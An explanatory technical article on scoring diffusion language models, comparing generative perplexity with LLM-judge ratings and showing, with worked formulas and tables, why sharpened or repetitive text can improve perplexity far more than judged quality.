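# Optimising text generators for perplexity or for an LLM judge: what it means when the two scores disagree

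## What are perplexity and an LLM judge, and how does a model get optimised against them?

Perplexity and LLM judging are two automatic ways to score computer-generated text. Perplexity measures how predictable the text is to a language model. An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instructed to grade a text or choose the better of two. Researchers use both scores as proxies, or stand-ins, for the quality people care about. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of such scores, notes that human judgement is still the standard approach and that its cost drives the search for substitutes.

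A developer may tune a text generator until the perplexity of its output improves several-fold, then find that an LLM judge rates the output about the same as before. Most of the evidence on this comes from diffusion language models, for which output perplexity became the standard score.

### Perplexity, on human text and on generated text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. The text first has to be cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiply the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur and the result is the probability of the whole text. Since that product shrinks as the text gets longer, a comparison needs a per-token figure. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define perplexity as the inverse of the text's probability, reduced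 to a per-token value by taking the $N$th root for a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256. The inverse of that is 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

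In practice, programs average the negative log-probability per token and then exponentiate the result. For the four tokens above, the average is 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and $e^{1.39}$ is 4. Large gains in perplexity can look more modest as changes in this average. For example, a fall in perplexity from 100 to 25 lowers the average by the same 1.39 nats per token.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that supplies the probabilities. Held-out perplexity fixes the text, using human writing outside the model's training data. Jurafsky and Martin compare three older-style models built from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On another 1.5 million words from the same paper, a model that uses only the frequency of each word has a perplexity of 962. One that also uses the preceding word gets 170, and one that uses the preceding two gets 109. Lower perplexity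 here means better prediction, provided the models share a vocabulary, but Jurafsky and Martin warn that it does not guarantee better performance on a task.

Generative perplexity is the perplexity that a separate, unchanging language model, the scorer, assigns to a batch of texts written by the generator under test. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for diffusion language models, adds up the scorer's negative log-probabilities over the whole batch, divides the total by the number of tokens and exponentiates the result. The arithmetic is the same as before, but this is not the generator's held-out perplexity, and the two numbers can move in different directions.

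The usual scorer is GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is still used partly because small research generators mostly learn from OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, therefore regard GPT-2 as a reasonable substitute for the data distribution. Scoring also takes little compute, since GPT-2 needs only one pass over each text.

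What separates the two kinds of perplexity is easiest to state with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. If $P$ is a fair coin and $Q$ is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.51 nats. With the coins swapped, it is 0.37 nats. The values differ because the divergence is an average over outcomes drawn from $P$, so swapping the coins changes how much weight each outcome gets.

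For texts of length $L$, with $P$ the distribution of human text and $R$ the model, Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, write the held-out score as

$$L \ln(\text{held-out perplexity}) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, R)$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of human text, its built-in unpredictability. Every model under comparison faces the same $H(P)$, so any difference between their scores is a difference in how well they match human writing. Generative perplexity offers no such guarantee. The generator supplies the text, and its score can improve simply because the text has become easier to predict.

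### How the generators work

Most language models in use are autoregressive. They produce text from left to right, one token at a time, and condition each token on those before it. A text of a thousand tokens therefore takes a thousand runs of the network, one after another, and the model cannot go back and change a poor early choice. But the probability of any text is simple to compute, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step.

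Researchers train a masked diffusion model by hiding a random share of the tokens in human text and having the network restore them. To generate text, the model starts with a row of blanks, perhaps 1,024 of them. At each step the network predicts a distribution over tokens for every remaining blank, and the program fills in some of them. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into two operations, selecting positions and predicting tokens there. The appeal of this kind of model is that sixteen steps can be enough for the whole text, but the tokens filled in during one step are drawn independently, so they may not fit together. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "she sell", where either "she sells" or "they sell" would have been fine.

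The two designs are closely related. Fathi, Scholak and Noël (2025), in *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation*, treat autoregression as the extreme case of diffusion in which each step settles exactly one token, always the next. Kuleshov and colleagues list openly released diffusion models of up to 100 billion parameters, including one from Google that starts from random tokens instead of blanks. But researchers typically first test new methods at around 150 million parameters, a size a university can afford, and generative perplexity is the main metric at that scale.

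The reason is that a masked diffusion model's probability for a finished text can't be computed exactly at ordinary lengths. The model could have produced the text by filling the blanks in many different orders, and the true probability is the sum over all of them. Three tokens already allow thirteen routes: six that fill one blank at a time and seven that fill two or three together. For $L$ tokens there are more than $L!$ routes (the product of all whole numbers up to $L$), which soon becomes too many for any computer to add up. Researchers can calculate a bound instead, but it is looser for some models than for others, so Pynadath and colleagues consider comparisons across different types of model unreliable. Scoring the output with somebody else's model avoids this problem.

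Many current models are an exception because they choose positions by a deterministic rule, such as filling the blanks where the network is most confident. Such a rule allows only one order for any given text. Turok and colleagues show that the sum then reduces to a single term, which a program can compute exactly by replaying the generation.

A trained network only outputs probabilities. The sampler is the procedure and settings that turn them into text, including the number of steps, the rule for choosing positions and the temperature. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) defines a generator as a set of trained weights plus a sampler, so the same weights with a different sampler are a different generator, with different scores.

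Temperature, $\tau$, controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens. If the network assigns token $v$ the raw score $r(v)$, the sampler draws it with probability

$$q(v) = \frac{e^{\,r(v)/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{\,r(u)/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of $\tau = 1$, the sampler uses the network's own probabilities. Below 1, the distribution sharpens. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the likelier one rises to 0.82 at a temperature of 0.9 and to 0.94 at 0.5. Even the small change at 0.9 adds up because the sampler applies it to every token, and rare tokens lose the largest share of their probability. Sharpening can also happen by accident. Amin and colleagues recount earlier work which found that 32-bit random numbers are too coarse to reach the rarest tokens, so a sampler using them behaves as if the temperature were lower.

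### Why unigram entropy appears beside perplexity

Very repetitive text can earn a good generative perplexity, because a scorer easily predicts a phrase that has just occurred. Papers therefore usually print a second number, unigram entropy. For one text, count how often each token $w$ appears and convert the counts into shares $\hat p(w)$. Then

$$H_{\text{uni}} = -\sum_w \hat p(w) \ln \hat p(w)$$

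and the published figure is the average over texts. A text that repeats one token has an entropy of 0. A text of 1,024 tokens, all different, would reach 6.93 nats. Human writing falls in between: in the OpenWebText validation set Pynadath and colleagues measured a mean of 5.43, with most texts between 5.2 and 5.7. A generator that comes in far below that range is probably repeating itself.

Shuffling the words of a text leaves its unigram entropy unchanged, so unigram entropy doesn't measure sense or grammar. It is also calculated for one text at a time. A generator that always produced the same richly worded page would have high unigram entropy, even though its joint entropy, the variety of whole texts it can produce, would be zero. Reporting joint entropy directly would be ideal, but Franca and Tong argue that a benchmark can't practically collect enough samples to estimate it without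 strong assumptions about its structure.

### What an LLM judge is asked to do

Franca and Tong describe generative perplexity as a double substitution, in which a model replaces the human reader and predictability replaces quality. An LLM judge removes the second substitution, because it is prompted to assess quality directly. But it still replaces the human reader with a model, which has its own biases.

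LLM judging developed as a way to evaluate chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used prompts that asked for a rating from 1 to 10 or a choice between two assistants' answers, and the judge could check each answer against the user's question. Small diffusion models usually generate text without a prompt, so the judge has no question to check the text against and often no facts to verify. That leaves it to rate fluency, coherence and general readability.

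In the simplest format, the judge grades each text on its own. In *Representation-based Masked Diffusion Model* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave each passage five scores from 1 to 10, for fluency, coherence, repetition, readability and overall quality. The paper averages the overall score across 256 passages per setting and uses a Gemini model as a second judge to check whether the ranking holds.

Other researchers have the judge compare two texts. The prompt in *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents two passages under randomly assigned labels and allows the judge to answer A, B or tie. It also instructs the judge not to assume that the longer passage is better. Researchers can convert many such verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A generator gains points by winning, and gains more by beating a highly rated opponent. A 400-point lead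 conventionally means expected odds of ten to one. Franca and Tong calculated Elo ratings from each of four judges. The scales differ, so ratings from different judges can't be compared directly.

Like perplexity, both formats fail to detect when a generator repeats itself across texts, so one that wrote the same excellent text over and over would do very well. Amin and colleagues designed GroupEval to catch this by showing the judge eight texts from the same generator at once. The judge gives each text 0, 1 or 2 points for each of readability, coherence, substance and freedom from degenerate patterns such as repetition, and these points are converted into a quality score out of 10. It also groups the usable texts by subject and structure, counting paraphrases as the same, to produce a separate diversity score. Eight texts of the same kind get 0 for diversity, two kinds with four texts each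 get 3.33, and eight different kinds get 10.

### Four routes to an optimised score

The most direct way to optimise a generator against a score is to train on it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces text, the score serves as a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward text more likely. An LLM judge's verdicts can serve as the reward; *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists learning from AI feedback among the main uses of pairwise judging. Diffusion models are harder to train this way because the standard algorithms need the probability of the text the model has just produced, which is hard to compute for these models. Kuleshov and colleagues describe approximations that avoid computing it exactly.

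A developer can also optimise against a score without changing the model's weights. The generator writes $N$ texts, and the developer keeps the one that scores best. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines this use of LLM judges, with both 0-to-100 grades and pairwise choices. A larger $N$ means stronger optimisation against the score, so the top-scoring text of a thousand is more likely than the top-scoring text of four to have been selected because of a quirk of the scorer.

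A generator can be optimised by tuning its sampler, which leaves the weights and the number of candidates unchanged. Amin and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.8 to 1.1 at two levels of numerical precision. They kept the sharpest setting whose unigram entropy stayed at 5 nats or above for most step counts, so they were optimising against perplexity and entropy. They fixed the setting before any judge had graded the output, so the judge's scores didn't influence the choice and are a fairly independent check on it.

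The last route can happen without anyone intending it. Research groups try many ideas, publish the ones with good numbers and build on one another's successes, so a field that reports generative perplexity will gradually collect methods that score well on it. Jurafsky and Martin warn of the same effect on a smaller scale, that a team that keeps testing on the same data ends up tuning to its peculiarities, even if it never trains on it. Diffusion models leave more room for this because their samplers have so many settings. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, points out that a sampler can trade diversity for quality, and that papers do not evaluate this trade-off in a standard way. One method can then look far better than another when the two differ only in how much diversity they trade for quality.

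## How much can perplexity improve while a judge's score barely moves?

Generative perplexity can fall almost fivefold while an LLM judge's quality score rises by a third of a point out of ten. Amin and colleagues found this in September 2026 by changing only a model's sampler.

### The same weights with a sharper sampler

The model was MDLM, a public masked diffusion model from 2024 with about 170 million parameters. Its standard sampler uses a temperature of 1 and 64-bit random numbers. The sharpened sampler lowers the temperature to 0.9 and uses 32-bit numbers, which sharpen the draws a little more. For each sampler and step count, Amin and colleagues generated 128 texts of 1,024 tokens and scored them with GPT-2 instead of the usual GPT-2 Large.

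The researchers limited sharpening by requiring a unigram entropy of at least 5 nats. At 1,024 steps, the sharpened texts average 5.01 nats. A temperature of 0.85 would have lowered perplexity further, from 21.8 to 16.3, but with an entropy of 4.82 nats, below the minimum. The size of the perplexity gain therefore depends partly on the minimum they chose.

### How GroupEval turns verdicts into scores

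The default judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Amin and colleagues showed it each group of eight texts in random order, without the generator, the sampler, the step count or the automatic scores. The judge first decided whether each text was valid. Empty, mostly corrupted or unreadable texts failed and counted as zero in the average. A valid text's quality score was the sum of its four marks multiplied by 1.25, so a text with the middle mark on everything scored 5.

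For diversity, if $V$ of the $n$ texts are valid and a share $p_k$ of those belongs to kind $k$, then

$$\text{diversity} = 10 \cdot \frac{V}{n} \cdot \frac{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln n}$$

If four of eight texts are invalid and the other four all differ, the score is $10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \ln 4 / \ln 8$, or 3.33.

Amin and colleagues divided the 128 texts from each setting into sixteen groups, then regrouped them with as few repeated pairings as possible, so the judge scored every text twice, once in each grouping. They wanted to compare texts with each other because, as they prove, a generator with only two different outputs can achieve the best possible trade-off between perplexity and unigram entropy.

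### The result at four step counts

In each pair below, the first figure is for the standard sampler and the second for the sharpened one.

| Steps | Perplexity | Fall in perplexity | Unigram entropy | Judged quality | Quality gain (95% interval) | Judged diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 357.6 → 102.2 | 3.5-fold | 5.79 → 5.35 | 3.85 → 4.36 | +0.50 (−0.08 to 1.08) | 6.00 → 7.57 |
| 64 | 154.9 → 41.3 | 3.8-fold | 5.71 → 5.27 | 4.69 → 5.00 | +0.31 (−0.21 to 0.82) | 8.28 → 8.79 |
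| 256 | 115.5 → 28.1 | 4.1-fold | 5.66 → 5.13 | 4.92 → 5.99 | +1.07 (0.42 to 1.73) | 8.67 → 9.02 |
| 1,024 | 107.1 → 21.8 | 4.9-fold | 5.63 → 5.01 | 5.15 → 5.47 | +0.32 (−0.20 to 0.85) | 8.07 → 8.75 |

Judged quality rose at every step count, but the interval excludes zero only at 256 steps. The gains are also small on the rubric's scale. One extra mark on one criterion raises a text's score by 1.25 points, so an average gain of 0.32 is equivalent to about one text in four earning one extra mark. Even the gain at 256 steps averages less than one extra mark per text.

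Diversity rose as well, although the texts used a narrower vocabulary. The drop in unigram entropy alone would therefore be a misleading guide to diversity here. At 16 steps, diversity rose partly because the share of invalid texts fell from 13.3% to 6.6%. The valid texts also became more varied, with the effective number of kinds in a group of eight rising from 4.73 to 5.74.

### Comparing a ratio with points on a scale

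The 4.9-fold improvement in perplexity isn't comparable with the 6% improvement in quality, because the judge's scale ends at 10. A score of 5.15 could rise at most 1.9-fold. Scores can also bunch at the bottom of the scale. In *Representation-based Masked Diffusion Model*, the judge's average for some settings is about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Logarithms make the perplexity side easier to read. At 1,024 steps the fall is

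$$\ln 107.1 - \ln 21.8 = 4.67 - 3.08 = 1.59 \text{ nats per token}$$

In other words, the scorer assigned the typical token of the sharpened text about 4.9 times as much probability. At 16, 64 and 256 steps the falls are 1.25, 1.32 and 1.41 nats. Nats and rubric points are both additive units, but one can't be converted into the other, because nats measure how predictable the text is and rubric points measure how highly the judge rates it.

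Similar falls in perplexity can come with different gains in judged quality, depending on what caused them. With the standard sampler, going from 16 steps to 1,024 lowers perplexity by 1.21 nats and raises the default judge's score by 1.30 points. Sharpening at 1,024 steps lowers perplexity more, by 1.59 nats, but raises the score by only 0.32 points. Amin and colleagues had four other judges score the same texts, and all but Qwen3 32B also gave the extra steps a larger gain than the sharpening.

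Sharpened text made in 16 steps has slightly better perplexity than standard text made in 1,024 steps (102.2 against 107.1). Yet all five judges rated the 16-step text lower, with the default judge giving it 4.36 against 5.15 for the standard text. The same weights can therefore produce two batches of text with nearly the same perplexity but clearly different judged quality. The sharpened sampler still saves steps, but fewer than perplexity suggests. Every judge rated its text at 256 steps above the standard sampler's at 1,024.

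### Five judges and the size of the gain

The table lists each judge's quality gain from sharpening. Bold marks a gain whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| | 16 steps | 64 steps | 256 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in perplexity | 3.5-fold | 3.8-fold | 4.1-fold | 4.9-fold |
| gpt-oss-120b (default) | +0.50 | +0.31 | **+1.07** | +0.32 |
| Gemma 4 26B | **+0.26** | **+0.34** | +0.21 | +0.29 |
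| Qwen3 32B | +0.04 | **+0.74** | **+1.45** | **+1.90** |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | **+0.90** | **+0.47** | **+0.45** | **+0.53** |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | **+2.45** | **+0.90** | **+0.54** | +0.28 |

The perplexity gain grows with every increase in steps. The judge's gain also grows under Qwen, but it shrinks from 2.45 points to 0.28 under Terra and hardly changes under Gemma. The size of the perplexity gain therefore would not have helped predict the size of the judge's gain. These four step counts are a weak test, because the perplexity gains all lie within a third of a nat of one another and most of the intervals around the judges' gains are wide.

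Amin and colleagues also tried 4 steps, where the text is so poor that the default judge rejected more than half of it. In a smaller comparison with GPT-2 Large as scorer, sharpening at 4 steps cut perplexity by a factor of 3.8, from 1,949 to 519. The judges Qwen and Luna scored the sharpened text higher, gpt-oss and Gemma scored it lower, and Terra gave every text zero.

From 16 steps up, the sharpened sampler scores higher for quality in all twenty comparisons, and the interval excludes zero in thirteen. Amin and colleagues conclude that the improvement is real, and the agreement between judges makes it hard to dismiss as one judge's quirk. Averaged over the four step counts, the gain ranges from about 0.3 points under Gemma to about 1.0 under Qwen and Terra, so "barely moves" describes only some judges' scores. The judges agree less about diversity, which rose in sixteen of the twenty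 comparisons, with three of the four exceptions coming from Gemma.

Twenty out of twenty is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all five judges read the same texts, so a lucky batch would skew all five judges' scores, and three of the five are OpenAI models. The intervals also don't account for the variation from generating new texts or asking the judge again. A second study in the same paper, with 40 texts per setting and the same default judge, provides a partial check. In that study, sharpening raised MDLM's quality by 0.57 points at 16 steps, 0.34 at 64 and 0.44 at 1,024, but lowered it at 256, from 5.70 to 5.41. The first study's 1.07-point gain at 256 steps, the only one that the default judge's intervals had separated from zero, therefore looks partly like luck. A gain of a few tenths of a point is a safer estimate for that judge, though no human readers have checked the scores.

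In theory, sharpening should also bring some real improvement, because a masked diffusion model draws the tokens of one step independently, which makes its text too random. Amin and colleagues illustrate this with two tokens, each with two equally likely values, that should match 70% of the time. Suppose the sampler fills both in the same step half the time, so that they match only by chance, at a rate of 50%. The other half of the time, it draws one token after seeing the other, and they match at the correct rate of 70%. The overall rate is then 60%. If sharpening raises the 70% to 90%, the overall rate becomes the correct 70%, even though 90% is a worse prediction of the second token.

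The problem persists even with many steps, because MDLM picks positions at random. With 1,024 steps for 1,024 tokens, 63% of tokens still share a step with at least one other. But Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't establish how much of the measured fall in perplexity comes from this repair and how much from the scorer assigning lower perplexity to predictable text. In their two-token example, the repair matters less as steps increase, whereas the measured perplexity gain is largest at 1,024 steps. The gain grows with the number of steps because of the 32-bit random numbers. Lowering the temperature alone reduces perplexity 3.3-fold at 16 steps and 2.9-fold at 1,024.

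### A better perplexity without better judged text

Sharpening MDLM improved both scores, though by unequal amounts. The scores disagree outright when MDLM is compared with a different model, DiDi-Instruct, which was distilled, meaning it was trained to produce in a few steps what its teacher model needs many steps to produce. Amin and colleagues took 40 texts per setting from each model and computed their perplexity with two scorers, GPT-2 Large and the newer Qwen3-8B-Base. The default judge graded the same texts in one blinded series that mixed groups from the two models.

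| Steps and sampler | DiDi's perplexity advantage (GPT-2 Large) | Judged quality, MDLM / DiDi | MDLM's lead in quality (95% interval) | Judged diversity, MDLM / DiDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, standard | 4.6-fold | 3.77 / 3.77 | 0.00 (−1.03 to 1.02) | 6.88 / 4.27 |
| 16, sharpened | 2.3-fold | 4.34 / 3.16 | +1.19 (0.41 to 1.99) | 6.61 / 1.96 |
| 64, standard | 3.8-fold | 4.30 / 4.09 | +0.20 (−0.85 to 1.21) | 8.02 / 5.27 |
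| 64, sharpened | 2.2-fold | 4.64 / 4.23 | +0.41 (−0.26 to 1.12) | 9.24 / 7.45 |
| 256, standard | 3.5-fold | 5.70 / 4.20 | +1.50 (0.39 to 2.65) | 8.70 / 6.59 |
| 256, sharpened | 1.8-fold | 5.41 / 4.69 | +0.72 (−0.21 to 1.64) | 9.27 / 6.23 |
| 1,024, standard | 3.3-fold | 5.09 / 4.33 | +0.77 (−0.25 to 1.73) | 7.85 / 5.24 |
| 1,024, sharpened | 1.5-fold | 5.53 / 4.47 | +1.06 (−0.07 to 2.22) | 9.30 / 7.08 |

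Across both scorers, DiDi's perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than MDLM's, a difference of 0.4 to 1.5 nats per token. MDLM had higher judged quality in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other, and it led in diversity in all eight. Amin and colleagues noticed that DiDi's texts often repeat chunks of sensible sentences, which are easy for a scorer to predict.

Only two of the eight quality intervals exclude zero. The tie at 16 steps is compatible with a lead of about a point for either model, so it does not show that they are equally good. All the quality scores in the table come from one judge. Luna and Terra also scored both models, but in separate runs with different numbers of texts. At 16 steps with the standard samplers, both scored DiDi higher than MDLM (4.86 to 4.47 from Luna, 2.53 to 1.00 from Terra). In the other seven pairings, both scored MDLM higher. DiDi may therefore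 have a real advantage with few steps and an unsharpened sampler, the setting distillation is meant for. With more steps, all three judges' scores indicate that its better perplexity does not come with better text.

The perplexity advantage depends somewhat on how perplexity is averaged across texts. The usual method pools the tokens of all texts before exponentiating. When Amin and colleagues instead computed a separate perplexity for the first document in each output and averaged the results, MDLM had the lower perplexity under the Qwen scorer in three of the eight comparisons.

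Sharpening DiDi's sampler roughly halved its perplexity, from 71.6 to 40.7 at 16 steps and from 30.1 to 15.1 at 1,024, but the judges' scores did not consistently improve. The default judge's scores stayed level or rose by up to 0.70 points, and Terra's changes ranged from +0.59 to −0.09, with every interval for both judges including zero. Luna gave the sharpened text lower scores at all four step counts, and the intervals exclude zero at 16 and 1,024 steps. The same change to the sampler produced a consistent, if modest, gain for MDLM.

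Perplexity was still informative within each model. Across DiDi's eight settings, perplexity and judged quality have a rank correlation of −0.93, where −1 would mean that the setting with lower perplexity always had the higher quality. For MDLM, the correlation is −0.57 with GPT-2 Large as scorer. Pooling the settings of both models weakens it to −0.20. Perplexity can therefore help a developer choose among settings for one model, but it would mislead someone choosing between these two models. Franca and Tong similarly found that the ranking of recent diffusion models changed substantially with the choice of metric.

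*Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (Jo, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a perplexity of 14.88 for 512 human-written texts from the OpenWebText validation set, scored with GPT-2 Large. Sharpened DiDi at 1,024 steps has about the same perplexity, 15.1, although the two groups' measurements are not strictly matched. The default judge gave this DiDi text 4.47 out of 10, lower than the 5.09 it gave unsharpened MDLM text with a perplexity of 103.8.

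### Loopholing, where both scores improved

Jo and colleagues also report both perplexity and a judge's score for a change to the model itself. A masked diffusion model normally discards its probabilities once the sampler has picked a token. Suppose the network gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 at one position, and 0.20 and 0.80 at another. If the sampler picks the second candidate both times, the next step has no record that the probabilities were nearly equal at the first position. The change, called loopholing, also passes the network's internal vector for each position to the next step.

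In October 2025, Jo and colleagues reported that loopholing lowered MDLM's generative perplexity at 1,024 steps from 108.9 to 49.1, a 2.2-fold drop (0.80 nats per token). For a diffusion model that starts from random tokens instead of blanks, perplexity fell from 74.0 to 28.8, a 2.6-fold drop (0.94 nats). Unigram entropy dropped only slightly, from 5.64 to 5.55 for the first model and from 5.55 to 5.42 for the second. The gain depends on having enough steps. At 32 steps, loopholing raised MDLM's perplexity from 199 to 248.

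GPT-4.1 then graded 512 texts from each model for consistency (keeping to one topic without self-contradiction) and naturalness (grammar and idiom). It graded each text four times, and Jo and colleagues averaged the results. Both scores rose with loopholing, and they describe the improvement in consistency as marked. They report the scores only in a chart, so the scores can't be compared point by point in the way GroupEval allows.

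This case fits the pattern only in part. As with MDLM's sharpening, perplexity improved by a large factor and the judge's scores improved too, but there was no reversal like the one with DiDi. The judging was also less demanding than GroupEval. A single judge read one text at a time and saw only the first document in each output, while perplexity covered the whole output.

Other evidence suggests that loopholing made the model better, not just more predictable. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, rose from 40.5% to 52.4%, though results on six multiple-choice tests stayed about the same. Training ordinary MDLM for twice as long, to match the extra computation loopholing needs, barely changed its generative perplexity (108.2).

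Loopholing makes the network's predictions more confident, so some of its perplexity gain could come from sharpening them, as a lower temperature does. The grids that Amin and colleagues published allow a rough check. An MDLM they trained, sampled at a temperature of 0.95 with 64-bit random numbers, reached a perplexity of 62.9 and an entropy of 5.46 at 1,024 steps. The loopholing model had a lower perplexity, 49.1, and a higher entropy, 5.55. The two groups used different sizes of GPT-2 as scorer, but the public MDLM's perplexity was similar with both, at 107.1 and 103.8. A lower temperature alone therefore probably doesn't account for loopholing's results.

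## Why can repetitive or incoherent text get a good perplexity?

A generator can lower its generative perplexity by writing text that is either closer to human writing or less varied. The score adds the two effects, and it is lowest for a generator that writes a single text over and over.

### Splitting the score into entropy and divergence

Let $G(x)$ be the probability that a generator, with its sampler, writes the text $x$, and let $R(x)$ be the probability that the scorer assigns to $x$. For texts of $L$ tokens, the log of generative perplexity times the text length is the average negative log-probability of a whole text:

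$$L \ln(\text{generative perplexity}) = \sum_x G(x)\,[-\ln R(x)]$$

For any text the generator can write, the bracket equals $-\ln G(x) + \ln \frac{G(x)}{R(x)}$, because the two $\ln G(x)$ terms cancel. Averaging each part separately gives

$$L \ln(\text{generative perplexity}) = \underbrace{\sum_x G(x)\,[-\ln G(x)]}_{H(G)} + \underbrace{\sum_x G(x) \ln \frac{G(x)}{R(x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, R)}$$

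$H(G)$ is the generator's joint entropy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, R)$ is its KL divergence from the scorer. Franca and Tong base their criticism of the score on this decomposition, as do Pynadath and colleagues.

$H(G)$ depends on the generator, unlike the entropy of human text in held-out perplexity, which is fixed. A loss of variety can therefore lower the score with no gain in accuracy. Pynadath and colleagues calculate that if the divergence stays the same and the entropy falls by $\delta$ nats per token, perplexity falls by a factor of $e^\delta$. A drop of 0.1 nats lowers perplexity by almost 10%, and a drop of 0.69 nats halves it.

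The divergence term barely penalises a generator for leaving out texts, because it averages over the generator's texts and not over human ones. A text the generator never writes has zero weight in the sum. Suppose a generator samples from the scorer's distribution, restricted to a set of texts that holds a thousandth of the total probability. Its divergence is $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats per text. Over 1,024 tokens, that is 0.007 nats per token, which adds less than 1% to the perplexity. The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R \,\|\, G)$, would be infinite because the generator never writes the remaining texts.

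### An example with three texts

Suppose that only three texts exist, each one token long, and that the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The table compares four generators.

| Generator's probabilities | Joint entropy | KL divergence from scorer | Sum | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 (too random) | 1.089 | 0.020 | 1.109 | 3.03 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 (perfect copy) | 1.040 | 0 | 1.040 | 2.83 |
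| 0.75, 0.25, 0 (third text missing) | 0.562 | 0.304 | 0.866 | 2.38 |
| 1, 0, 0 (stuck on the first text) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.00 |

Between the first two rows, both the entropy and the divergence fall. The generator loses some variety and becomes more accurate, much as sharpening can repair a masked diffusion model whose text is too random. Below the second row, each further loss of variety makes the generator less accurate. The divergence rises, but the entropy falls by more, so the perplexity keeps improving. A generator that always produces the first text gets a perplexity of 2.00, which is better than the 2.83 of a perfect copy of the scorer.

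Held-out perplexity would rank those two the other way round. On texts drawn from the scorer's distribution, the perfect copy again gets 2.83, but the stuck generator's perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to half of those texts.

Generative perplexity doesn't show whether the third text is missing or rare. A generator with probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 would also get 2.38.

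### Why a single text is optimal

The same thing happens with any scorer and texts of any length. Let $x^\star$ be the text to which the scorer gives the highest probability. No text has a lower negative log-probability than $x^\star$, and the log score is a weighted average of these values, with the weights $G(x)$. An average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, so

$$\sum_x G(x)\,[-\ln R(x)] \;\ge\; -\ln R(x^\star)$$

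A generator that always writes $x^\star$ reaches this minimum. Any other generator scores worse, unless it writes only texts that are as probable as $x^\star$ under the scorer. A perfect copy of the scorer gets $H(R)$, which is higher than the minimum unless the scorer assigns all texts the same probability.

Franca and Tong also show that a developer could start with a perfect copy of the scorer, gradually turn it into a generator that writes only $x^\star$, and see the score improve at every step. As the share $\alpha$ of cases in which it writes $x^\star$ rises from 0 to 1, the log score falls in a straight line from $H(R)$ to $-\ln R(x^\star)$. The proof makes no assumption about the scorer, so replacing GPT-2 Large with a better model changes which text is optimal, but the optimum is still a single text.

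### The likelihood trap

The most likely text can be a bad one, just as the most likely result of tossing a biased coin many times can be unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, though a typical sequence has about 60. A model with the correct probabilities would give the all-heads sequence a perplexity of 1.67 and typical sequences a perplexity of about 1.96. Similarly, human writing regularly includes words that are not the most predictable choice.

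Researchers saw this problem in autoregressive models before diffusion models made generative perplexity a standard score. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) trace it to papers from 2020, including one by Holtzman and colleagues on "text degeneration". These papers found that maximising likelihood led to highly predictable, repetitive text. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2020) then compared likelihood with human ratings and found that the ratings rose with likelihood up to a point but fell at the highest likelihoods, a pattern that became known as the likelihood trap.

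Repetitive text can easily get a good perplexity because each repeat of a phrase makes an autoregressive model more likely to write it again. Generative perplexity is computed with an autoregressive model, so such loops get high probabilities even when another generator wrote them.

### Four samplers that involve no training

The optimal text is an extreme case that no one would publish. Franca and Tong built four samplers to test whether less obvious nonsense also scores well. The samplers use only token and phrase counts from the training corpus, with no learned parameters and no access to the scorer. The table compares them with human text and three trained models. All texts are 1,024 tokens long and are either taken from OpenWebText or modelled on it.

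| Source | How it produces a text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| Periodic-400 | Cycles through the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Plaid | Trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters | 20.7 | 5.32 |
| Autoregressive baseline | Trained model | 35.3 | 5.58 |
| Mirror-5000 | Draws 512 of the 5,000 most common tokens at random, then copies them | 40.8 | 5.20 |
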